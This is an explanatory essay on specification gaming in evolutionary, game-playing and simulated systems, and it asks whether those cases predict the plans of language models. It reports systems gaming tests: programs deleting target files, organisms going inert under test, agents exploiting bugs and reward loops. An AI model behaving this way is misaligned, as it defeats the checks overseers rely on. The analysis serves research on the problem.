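# Specification gaming before language models and the idea that AI samples arbitrary plans

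## What do "specification gaming" and "sampling plans" mean?

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, published experiments in which he bred simulated creatures and scored each one on its average speed over the ground. The creatures in his early populations became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them enough speed to score well without useful legs.

Researchers call a result like this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but not as intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes the story of the falling creatures among many first-hand accounts from people who evolved programs and robots. Similar accounts came from video games and robotics between the 1990s and about 2020, and some writers on AI risk began to treat them as a preview of how more capable AI would behave. They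 argue that a capable AI will choose any plan that scores well, however strange or harmful, because nothing makes its plans resemble the ones people would make. However, the systems in those cases had mostly started from random behaviour, while today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains them to pursue a score.

### Two ways to search for a high score

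An evolutionary algorithm breeds solutions. The programmer first decides how to write a candidate down as data, a kind of digital genome; for a walking robot this could be the numbers that control its joints. The computer fills a population with random genomes and then repeats a cycle:

1. It runs every candidate and scores it with a fitness function. For the robot, Lehman and colleagues suggest the distance it covers before it falls.
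2. It drops the low scorers and copies the high scorers. This is selection.
3. It changes a few elements of each copy at random, and often mixes the genomes of two parents. This is variation.
4. The altered copies become the next generation, and the cycle starts again.

Lehman and colleagues compare the procedure to horse breeding, where the breeder picks the fastest animals and hopes for faster foals. No step requires knowing why a genome scored well.

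Reinforcement learning (RL) works on a decision-maker that improves through trial and error, which is how Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, define the field. The agent is the part that makes choices, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, usually written π. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes in essence as

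V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s₀ is the starting state, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. In one simple version, the agent begins with an arbitrary policy and usually takes the action that has looked best so far, but sometimes, say one step in ten, it tries a random action. When a high reward follows, the algorithm makes the actions that led to it more likely.

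The designer has to specify everything they want through the reward. Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, advises designers to use the reward to specify what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program should earn reward only for winning. If it also earns reward for capturing pieces, it may find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game.

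Evolution and RL both search for higher scores, and the designer's purpose guides the search only as far as the score and the environment express it. This similarity matters more here than their differences, which are that evolution usually scores a whole lifetime and changes genomes blindly, while RL can assign credit to single actions. Sims, for example, wanted creatures that could move around, but what he wrote into his program was a formula for average speed.

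### What counts as gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI company DeepMind gave the usual definition of the term, which is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Researchers often call this "reward hacking" when the system learned from a reward signal, and "reward hacking" is the common term for language models.

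The definition of specification gaming depends on a gap between two objectives, which *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) calls the ideal specification and the design specification. Suppose someone wants a robot to move a mug across a room quickly without breaking anything. The ideal specification is that wish, fully spelled out. The design specification is what the designer actually programs, perhaps a formula that encourages distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. The formula is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for the wish. The revealed specification is how the robot behaves once it is running. In specification gaming, that behaviour fits the formula but not the wish.

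Read literally, this definition would also cover many mediocre solutions, since a clumsy solution can score points without satisfying the designer much. Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), the best-known public list of cases, uses a narrower definition. It covers both fitness functions and reward functions, but is meant for behaviours that are clearly hacks rather than merely suboptimal solutions. For example, a creature that topples over instead of walking belongs on the list, but one that shuffles along awkwardly does not, because it is still walking, though poorly.

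Krakovna admits that the category is somewhat vague, and it probably has to be. Krakovna and colleagues put surprising solutions on a spectrum. The good end includes Move 37, which startled human experts and helped DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers concede that they have no objective way to tell the good end from the bad. Whether a solution is good or bad depends on what the designer wanted. For example, someone who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can find high scores in an Atari game has no reason to mind a loophole.

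Specification gaming differs from an ordinary bug in the learning code. If a programmer gets a sign wrong in that code, the agent may get steadily worse because the learning process has failed. In specification gaming the learning process works, and Krakovna and colleagues locate the fault in the description of the task. Many cases do involve bugs, but as loopholes. For example, a physics simulator contains an error, and the search settles on a behaviour that exploits it because that behaviour scores well. Krakovna and colleagues count this as misspecification too, because the designer had assumed, probably without thinking about it, that the simulated physics was sound.

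They find another such assumption about the reward. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as something outside the agent that it cannot change at will. That is safe enough in a sealed simulation, but in the real world a reward function is stored on some computer, and an agent could in principle alter it. Krakovna and colleagues call this reward tampering.

Specification gaming also differs from failure to learn, in which the score stays low. Murphy distinguishes reward hacking from the problem of sparse reward, where almost every state and action earns zero. A chess program rewarded only for winning may have exactly the right reward and still fail to learn, because it hardly ever wins by chance. A stronger learning algorithm helps with sparse reward but can make gaming worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, leaving the weaker one closer to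 what the designer meant.

In practice the cure for one problem often brings on the other. Designers deal with sparse reward by adding small bonuses for apparent progress, which is known as reward shaping. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for contact with the ball. It might learn to touch the ball, break contact and touch it again, over and over, and ignore the match. One form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Give every state s a number Φ(s) for how promising it looks, and for a move from s to s′ pay the bonus

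F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts. Take γ = 1. Moving up to the ball earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s), moving away again costs exactly the same amount, and going round in circles pays nothing.

None of these definitions requires the system to know that it is cheating, or to know anything, and none requires its behavior to be strange. Krakovna and colleagues mention a student who copies a classmate's homework. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that learned it would get fish for bringing in litter, hid a supply, and tore off small pieces to trade one at a time. A plan can game its objective and still be obvious to any schoolchild. So a long list of gamed objectives does not by itself show that the plans behind them were alien, which is a separate claim that needs its own terms.

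### Drawing a plan from a set of plans

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses "plan" to mean a sequence of actions that pushes the world towards some state that is hard to reach. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of disaster from advanced AI.) Thoughts and text count as actions, so an email, a proof or a few hundred lines of code can be a plan or part of one.

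Of all the plans anyone could write down for a task, the ones that work usually form a large and mixed set. A system that training has made successful will carry out one of them. Saying that the system "samples" a plan means that an observer who knows only that the plan works should treat it as a draw from this set, and expect it to have the features that most plans in the set have. The term describes what to expect from a system whose workings nobody can read, and doesn't imply that the computer literally picks from a list of complete plans.

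What to expect then depends on how likely each plan was to come up before success entered into it. This is the prior, and it combines with success by a standard rule of probability:

P(plan | success) ∝ P(plan) × P(success | plan)

The first factor can have a large effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10,000 creature designs reach the speed Sims was looking for, of which 100 walk and 9,900 fall, twitch or exploit an error in the simulator. If the search is equally likely to produce any of the 10,000, the chance of getting a walker is 1 percent. If it is a thousand times likelier to produce any given walker than any given non-walker, the walkers have a combined weight of 100,000 against 9,900 for the rest, and the chance rises to about 91 percent. The task, the score and the set of successful designs are the same in both cases.

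We therefore learn very little from counting the successful plans until we know how the search weights them. The random-plan picture is the view that a capable AI's plans resemble a draw from all the plans that would succeed, with no special pull towards those humans would make. MIRI relies on this picture when it argues that a random plan able to achieve a superhumanly ambitious technical goal would very probably kill everyone, although it weights plans by length instead of drawing them uniformly. A commenter on the copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* on the web forum LessWrong made a related point about neural networks. The standard training method, the commenter said, already favours simple networks among all those that fit the data, so it is wrong to speak of a random draw from the whole set. The comment is about networks and not plans, but real training processes do have leanings,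 and a language model's leanings come largely from people.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers typically make a language model in three stages, though they vary and mix the stages.

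The first is pretraining. The developer gathers a huge body of text, most of it by human authors, and adjusts the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The quantity to minimise is

loss = − Σ log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

which is zero for a model that foresees every token with certainty and grows as the text becomes more surprising to it. This is imitative learning: the model gains its skills by predicting what people would write. Prediction is itself a proxy. Rudner and Toner call it a powerful, though far from perfect, stand-in for giving a sensible response to any prompt. But at this stage nothing rewards the model for bringing about a result in the world.

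A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so the second stage tunes it on human preferences. Developers often begin with examples of good answers. Then people compare pairs of the model's own answers and pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. RL adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In the terms used above, the language model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each new token is an action. The method predates today's chatbots built on language models. Rudner and Toner describe a simulated robot that learned a backflip from hundreds of human judgments on pairs of videos. The reward model is still a proxy, since it can be wrong about what people want, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that agents can game a learned reward too.

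The third stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces human opinion with a check that a computer can run. For example, a program the model writes either passes its tests or fails, and its final answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong. Over many attempts, training makes the model more likely to do whatever it did in the successful ones. Rudner and Toner point out that learning from human examples is limited by what humans can demonstrate, a limit that test suites do not have. But passing the tests is only a proxy for working software, and an automatic check of the final result does not measure how the model got there.

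Like Sims's experiment, RLVR combines a score with a search for whatever raises it, but the starting point is very different. Sims supplied blocks, joints and simulated physics, and his first generations were random assemblies of them. A language model's first attempt at a programming task already looks like something a programmer might write, because it learned from text that programmers wrote. The score is still computed without reference to the designer's purpose, which is a reason to expect the old failures to return in full. But the search now begins with human plans and may never need to go beyond them. It is an open question whether the record of systems that started from almost nothing tells us about systems that start from human text.

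## What did artificial evolution find when it was given a goal?

Sims's falling creatures evolved in a fairly small search. He started with random bodies, each with a randomly wired control circuit. He typically kept 300 creatures at a time, let the best fifth survive each generation, and stopped after 50 to 100 generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, he averaged each land creature's speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds.

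Sims hoped for clever limbs or bodies that moved like snakes, but a tall body can score more easily by falling over. It stores energy while standing, and gravity releases that energy when it tips. If an upright tower of height H topples without sliding, its centre moves sideways by H/2, so its average speed over ten seconds is H/20 per second. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much, and it doesn't need working joints or a control circuit. Some of Sims's creatures also somersaulted, which kept them moving for longer.

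To fix this, Sims began each trial by switching off friction and the creature's muscle forces and letting the body settle until its centre of mass stopped sinking, so that a tower would fall before he started measuring speed. His later runs produced creatures that crawled like lizards, pulled themselves along like inchworms, or hopped. Others wagged an appendage in the air and rocked forward. Sims accepted those too, because he used "walking" loosely to mean any way of moving on land.

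The story has become more colourful since 1994, when Sims gave it two sentences. He wrote that it can be necessary to "prevent creatures from generating high velocities by simply falling over", and then described the settling period. The tall, rigid bodies and the somersaults appear in the account by Lehman and colleagues. Sims is a co-author of that account, so the details probably come from him, but more than two decades after the runs. In a version that circulates online, he limits how tall the creatures can grow, which is not the remedy he described. Sims clearly saw such results as cheating. His web page on the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, mentions a reel of bloopers showing "unexpected methods of cheating".

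### Two definitions of a jump

Peter Krcah, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, later built on Sims's work with a different simulator. He wanted creatures that jumped as high as possible, and he had to turn "jump" into a number. His first fitness function was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test:

F₁ = max over time of h(centre of gravity)

This mostly worked. Lehman and colleagues report creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. But F₁ measures height above the ground, so a creature can score well without jumping. If the centre of gravity is halfway up the body, a 15 cm creature's centre starts at 7.5 cm and peaks at about 14.5 cm. A motionless 30 cm tower has its centre at 15 cm, so it scores higher. Some of Krcah's runs produced tall, static towers.

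His second function followed the creature's lowest block instead. Call the block that is nearest the ground at the start b. Then

F₂ = max over time of h(b)

A static tower now scores nothing, because its lowest block stays on the floor. In the next experiments, some very tall creatures scored nearly ten times as high as the earlier jumpers, which surprised Krcah until he watched them. Each had a few large blocks at the top of a long, thin pole. At the start of the test, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the body turned over. Since the foot was block b, the formula counted its rise as an enormous jump.

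F₂ is flawed because it measures the block that was lowest at the start, even when that block is no longer the lowest. The anecdote ends without a third definition, but Sims had already described a better one in 1994, the maximum height of the creature's lowest part. If "lowest part" means whichever part is lowest at each moment, the tower scores zero and the pole scores very little, because its head is near the floor when its foot is high. A creature can score only by getting its whole body off the ground. Krcah's second attempt was much closer to this definition than his first, but it still failed badly.

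### Errors in simulated physics

In those cases the simulated bodies obeyed the simulated laws of motion, and the problem was what the researcher measured. Sims also found cases where the measure was reasonable but the simulated physics was faulty. He scored swimmers on their speed through the water, and some reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies.

Lehman and colleagues trace this to the way the simulator calculated motion. A simulator advances in small steps of time, Δt. Sims at first used the Euler method, which takes the current velocity v and acceleration a and treats both as constant until the next step:

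x_new = x + v·Δt

v_new = v + a·Δt

This is slightly wrong whenever the acceleration is changing, and the error can create energy. The standard textbook example is a weight bouncing on a spring. Putting its acceleration, −ω²x, into the two lines above shows that its energy grows at every step by a factor of

1 + (ωΔt)²

where ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second. With 100 steps a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 0.4 percent per step, and one that bounces ten times a second gains about 39 percent. Sims's swimmers were more complicated than a spring, but the pattern was the same. The method worked well for typical motion, and fast twitching produced free energy. The simulator he described in 1994 uses a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the length of the step.

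His jumpers exploited a different fault, an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air if it brought the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. Sims had to fix that too. He warned that creatures will "inevitably" exploit any bug that leaks energy, even round-off errors, and he called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator.

Nick Cheney and colleagues ran into a similar problem while evolving soft robots, simulated creatures made up of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how short a time step each creature needed. It used short steps for creatures with many cells, which it treated as unstable, and long steps for creatures with few. The search ended up with creatures of only a few cells. Their bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and longer steps let them sink deeper. The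 simulator then pushed the cells back out with an upward force. This added energy that the creature had not spent, and the creature vibrated quickly across the ground.

The team fixed the problem by adding damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum size of a creature, and changing how the time step was calculated. Any one of the original rules would have looked harmless to someone reading the code. It is reasonable to save computation by using a long time step for a simple creature, or to push a sunken cell back to the surface.

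In 1997 Robert Feldt wanted software to control the brake that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly but smoothly, so the score favoured low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, and he became suspicious.

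The simulator stored the braking force as a number of limited size, which can roll over to zero when it grows too large. For example, a counter that holds values up to 65,535 returns to 0 when 1 is added. Feldt's search had found controllers that produced a force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which meant no stress and a perfect score. In reality, such a large force would have made for a terrible brake. Lehman and colleagues don't say how Feldt repaired the calculation, but the episode contributed to his later work on using evolution to find software bugs.

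Fixing an exploited flaw did not always lead to a good solution. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and scored them with the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The winning arrangement put every atom at the same point. After the physicists patched the model, the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

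### Tests that a broken program could pass

GenProg repairs faulty computer programs by evolution. A user supplies the program and a set of tests, and GenProg makes and mixes variants of the code. Its fitness function is the number of tests a variant passes. Developers now use a similar score in RLVR. Lehman and colleagues say that GenProg often succeeded, but they describe three occasions when it passed the tests without repairing the program.

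MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers to be out of order. A complete test would also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input. The people who wrote the tests probably left this out because no human programmer would try to fix a sorting program by discarding the numbers.

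In another set of experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, though all of them were still visibly broken. One variant had deleted the target files when it ran. The scoring code then had nothing to compare outputs against, and it gave full marks to every program in the population. The perfect scores came from this one program's deletion of the shared files, rather than from a trick that selection had built up over many generations.

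In the third case, the researchers limited how much processor time a variant could use, to stop programs from running forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program does no computation. In all three projects, the researchers rewrote the score or prohibited the unwanted behaviour. GenProg eventually produced properly repaired programs.

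Charles Ofria had a harder time closing the loophole in his test. He worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. Nobody writes a fitness function for them, because the programs that copy themselves fastest spread. Organisms that perform certain tasks run faster, and so copy themselves faster. To study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, Ofria needed to stop them from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system and measured how quickly the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. If it was faster than its parent, he deleted it.

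Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria's filter removed mutants that copied themselves quickly in a test environment, but Ofria eventually noticed that this environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. They seemed lifeless in the test, so the filter didn't remove them, and they copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

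Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one, so that organisms could no longer tell the two apart by their inputs. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because organisms now performed the useful tasks at random, only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of looking slow in the test, and if it passed, it could still benefit from the task later. Ofria finally solved the problem by measuring copying rates in the normal environment. He tracked them along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

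Evolution also exploited a regularity in a test of learning. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were edible and which were poisonous. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and used little of their sensory input. The researchers had strictly alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by responding to each object in the opposite way from the last. This strategy stopped working when they randomized the order.

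### Circuits that used the room around them

A simulator contains only the physics programmed into it. Two groups of experiments in the south of England ran evolution on real electronics, where candidates could use any behavior of the hardware.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes evolving a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose connections software can rewrite. Thompson used a corner of 100 logic cells, described their settings with 1,800 bits, and started with 50 random bit strings. An engineer would normally use a clock or an external timing component for this task, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, around 100,000 times faster than the tones change, and many people told him that it could not be done.

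He played each circuit five bursts of either tone, in random order, and added up the output voltage i over each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the score was

fitness = | k₁ Σ i(1 kHz bursts) − k₂ Σ i(10 kHz bursts) |

so a circuit did well if its average output was high for one tone and low for the other. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than one percent, but they were essential. When Thompson set them equal, circuits that merely copied the input to the output earned a little credit from small measurement effects, and the search got stuck on them. He chose the constants so that such a circuit would score zero, which closed a loophole before the main run.

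The best circuit behaved perfectly after about 4,100 generations. Thompson then held cells at fixed values, one after another, and found that only 32 mattered. Some of the 32 had no wired path through which they could affect the output. Performance still suffered badly when one of these was held fixed, so it must have influenced its neighbours some other way, perhaps through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

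This circuit was less fragile than retellings tend to suggest. Thompson reports that it worked perfectly across the 10 °C range that the population had experienced during evolution, with occasional errors outside it. Lehman and colleagues say that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab. When Thompson moved the circuit to a different part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored full performance. To evolve circuits that worked more widely, he proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages.

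It would be a mistake to file this under specification gaming without qualification.

The circuit did tell the tones apart, and Thompson had deliberately dropped the usual design rules to see what evolution would do with the chip's physics. Engineers take for granted that a design will work equally well on any chip of the same type, but this design didn't, and the score didn't test for that.

The gap was wider in an experiment by Paul Layzell, which Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described in 2002. Layzell connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches and tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The target was 25 kHz, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Oscillation hardly ever arises by chance in a network of transistors, and early runs that rewarded only oscillation went nowhere.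 Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. The score became

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

for frequencies above 60 Hz, and just a below that. Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, k is a constant, and f_min / f_max is close to 1 when the frequency is steady. The circuit's output was sampled 20 times over 2 milliseconds.

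Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and those signals stayed steady long enough to pass a 2-millisecond test. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Layzell had added a bonus for strong signals to help the search get started, and this bonus rewarded amplifiers.

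Bird and Layzell found other circuits that depended on nearby equipment. Some earlier circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current was escaping to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell were interested in how new senses evolve, and the radio circuit had acquired one that nobody had specified, so they did not present it as a fault to repair. They argued that a simulation could practically never produce this result, because a programmer has to decide in advance which signals exist.

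### Why the loophole often came first

A search could find a loophole without being designed to find one, but only if the loophole scored well and random changes could reach it. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a gap in the measure is often "functionally simpler" than doing what the experimenter wanted. Walking requires several joints to move in rhythm, whereas falling over only requires height. Similarly, a program that always returns an empty list can ignore its input, so it is simpler than one that correctly sorts every possible list.

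In an experiment that involved no cheating, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici saw how much it matters whether a solution is easy for evolution to find. They evolved the connections between two light sensors and two wheels on small robots that had to drive towards a light. A well-known hand-made design steers with gentle corrections to the left and right, but many of the evolved robots spun their way to the light in loops. The researchers analysed the possible genomes and found that an extremely large share produced spinning, while only a tiny share produced the classic design, which needed a delicate balance. Spinning was also a better solution in some respects, because spinning robots held up better at high speed and got stuck in corners less often.

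Simplicity does not explain every case. Thompson's circuit took thousands of generations to perfect, and Ofria's organisms got past his second test by behaving randomly, which he had not foreseen. But many of the exploits were shortcuts, and closing them often changed which solution the search reached first. The same blind process of mutation and selection that had produced the towers and the empty lists then produced Sims's crawling creatures and GenProg's repaired programs.

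## What did game-playing and robot agents find?

Video games already keep score, so researchers who train an agent on one can use its score as the objective. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that game designers often spend years refining the score and the rest of the game so that people learn to play well, but that what guides people may still be a poor guide for a learning algorithm. In the 2010s several researchers ran into this problem in games, and others met a similar one in robotics, where they usually had to write the score themselves.

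These cases came from three different methods, though lists often file them all under reinforcement learning. In gradient-based RL, the policy is a neural network, and the algorithm estimates whether slightly raising or lowering each of the network's adjustable numbers would bring more reward. Evolution uses random changes and selection instead. Search may involve no training, since a program can try sequences of moves in a copy of the game and play the best one. The method matters for the idea that AI samples arbitrary plans because each method has its own prior, which makes some plans much easier to find than others.

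### A boat that never finished the race

In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI describes an agent it trained by RL to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

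The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players. OpenAI's post does not name the learning algorithm or say how many training runs produced this behavior.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, but OpenAI says they were the game's own score. That score probably worked well enough for human players because people who start a racing game already want to win the race.

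An obvious repair is to add a reward for finishing, but whether that works depends on the discount factor, the number γ that sets how much later reward counts. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose one lap of the lagoon earns r = 10 points, and crossing the finish line earns F = 100 points and ends the game. Let γ be the discount per lap, and let the finish line be N laps' worth of travel away. If we ignore any targets on the way to the finish, circling forever is worth

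rγ + rγ² + rγ³ + … = rγ / (1 − γ)

and finishing is worth Fγᴺ. If the line is only one lap away (N = 1), circling wins when

γ > 1 − r/F = 0.9

So an agent will circle if it gives future reward enough weight, and otherwise it will finish. If a lap takes 100 decisions, a discount factor of 0.9 per lap is about 0.999 per decision.

If the line is five laps away, circling gives more discounted reward than racing when r > Fγ⁴(1 − γ). The right-hand side is largest at γ = 0.8, where it is about 8.2 points. Since r is 10, circling is better at every discount factor. A short-sighted agent puts little value on a distant finish, and a far-sighted one values the endless laps more than the finish. The finishing reward would have to exceed about 122 points for any agent to prefer racing, and even then only agents with a discount factor near 0.8 would.

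OpenAI suggested other remedies. The agent could learn from human demonstrations, since the vast majority of people would try to complete the course. People could also judge the agent's episodes, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough. It presented these as research directions and did not report having fixed the agent.

### Two ways to score in Q*bert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested whether a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s could compete with newer ones on Atari games. Their agent was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers that started out random. In each round they made 798 copies, added random noise to every number in each copy, and let each copy play one game. They ranked the copies only by game score and started the next round from a weighted average of the best 50.

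Chrabaszcz and colleagues singled out two solutions that their agents found in Q*bert, a game about jumping between platforms. In one, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so it could keep repeating the cycle. This was possible partly because the researchers chose not to end an episode at the first death, so that agents could learn strategies that spanned several lives.

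The other solution exploited a bug in the game. The agent completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers did not know, the game did not move on to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the agent gained close to a million points before the episode's time limit.

They evaluated this network in 30 games with slightly different openings, and it scored poorly in 22 of them. According to the results table, the three Q*bert runs averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points over 30 games each after the full training time. Eight games near a million points would produce an average like the first. Even one such game would have added roughly 33,000 to either of the other averages, so neither of those runs can have exploited the bug in that way. So at these settings, one run in three found the bug, and the resulting network used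 it in about a quarter of its games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say how many runs found the enemy-baiting cycle.

The solutions that did recur were duller. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most of the evolutionary runs produced roughly the same behaviour: the agent dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and died when its oxygen ran out. This was just poor play, but it was easy to reach and scored much better than random behaviour, so the researchers thought evolution had trouble escaping from it.

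They made no attempt to repair the Q*bert exploits, since they were only comparing algorithms by score.

### Pausing Tetris

The Tetris case comes from a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console, and uses neither RL nor evolution. Tom Murphy (not the Murphy whose account of reinforcement learning appeared earlier) describes it in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013). He published the paper at a joke conference, with a disclaimer that the work was 100 percent real.

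Murphy wanted a method that needed no detailed knowledge of any particular game. The console has only 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and facts such as the score or the player's position are usually stored at fixed places in it. He recorded himself playing for a short time, and his software looked for groups of bytes whose values tended to go up during the recording. It compared the bytes in a group in order of importance, as we compare times by the hour first and then the minute. The program treated increases in these values as winning. Nobody told it what a completed line was, or that it should avoid losing.

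The program chose its moves by searching. It kept 40 possible continuations of the game, each a sequence of button presses. It built most of these sequences from ten-frame pieces of Murphy's own play. It took the first ten frames of each continuation as a possible opening, tried each opening in a simulated console followed by the various continuations, and scored where they led. Then it committed to the best opening and repeated the process.

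Murphy's program played Super Mario Bros. quite well and Tetris terribly. Placing a piece in Tetris earns a few points, which the program probably counted as progress, so it stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused.

The program could pause because, on this console, the pause button also starts a game from the menu. Murphy had pressed it in his recording, so it became one of the program's building blocks. Pausing probably also improved the score a little. Writing about another game, Murphy suggests that a paused state looked like modest progress because some bytes kept rising, such as the one that tracks the position in the music.

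The program also paused the other game, Bubble Bobble, when its prospects were bad. It once waited about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, while it discarded one set of continuations after another. When it found a good one by chance, it unpaused and quickly killed three monsters. The pausing therefore occurred in two games, although Murphy's account of Tetris seems to rest on a single playthrough. He disliked the idea of simply banning the pause button and suggested letting the program skip a turn instead, so that it could look for better continuations without pausing the game.

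### Monsters that never fired

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed, as with the boat, and cases where the environment is flawed, as with the blinking platforms in Q*bert. A designer has to change the reward in the first kind of case and fix bugs or add constraints in the second. The researchers admit that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment specify the task together.

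In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used an environment that a neural network had learned from examples, so it was bound to have flaws. Their task came from a research version of the shooting game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across the room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

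The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers, and a second to take the agent's action and predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The second network could then simulate the game, and they trained a very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, to survive as long as possible in that simulation. They used gradient methods to train the two large networks and an evolutionary algorithm to train the controller, which found the exploit.

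In early experiments, the controller moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. These moves worked only in the imitation. The predicting network had learned from random play, so it was unreliable in situations that random play seldom produced. The search for long survival favoured controllers that steered into those situations. The controller also received the predicting network's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

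Their repair was to make the imitation less predictable. The second network produced a range of possible next states with probabilities, and a setting called temperature controlled how much randomness went into the choice among them. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 games of the real Doom task:

| Temperature | Average survival in the learned model | Average survival in the real game |
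|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model failed to fire whatever the agent did, so the controller got an almost perfect score without needing any special moves to stop them. In the real game it was no better than random play, which survives for 210 steps. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the model and beat the best published score of 820. Higher temperatures added randomness, which made exploits harder to find, but too much made the task hard to learn, so the researchers had to look for a good setting by trial and error. They do not report the share of games in which the early controller stopped the monsters from firing.

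### A flipped brick and a false grasp

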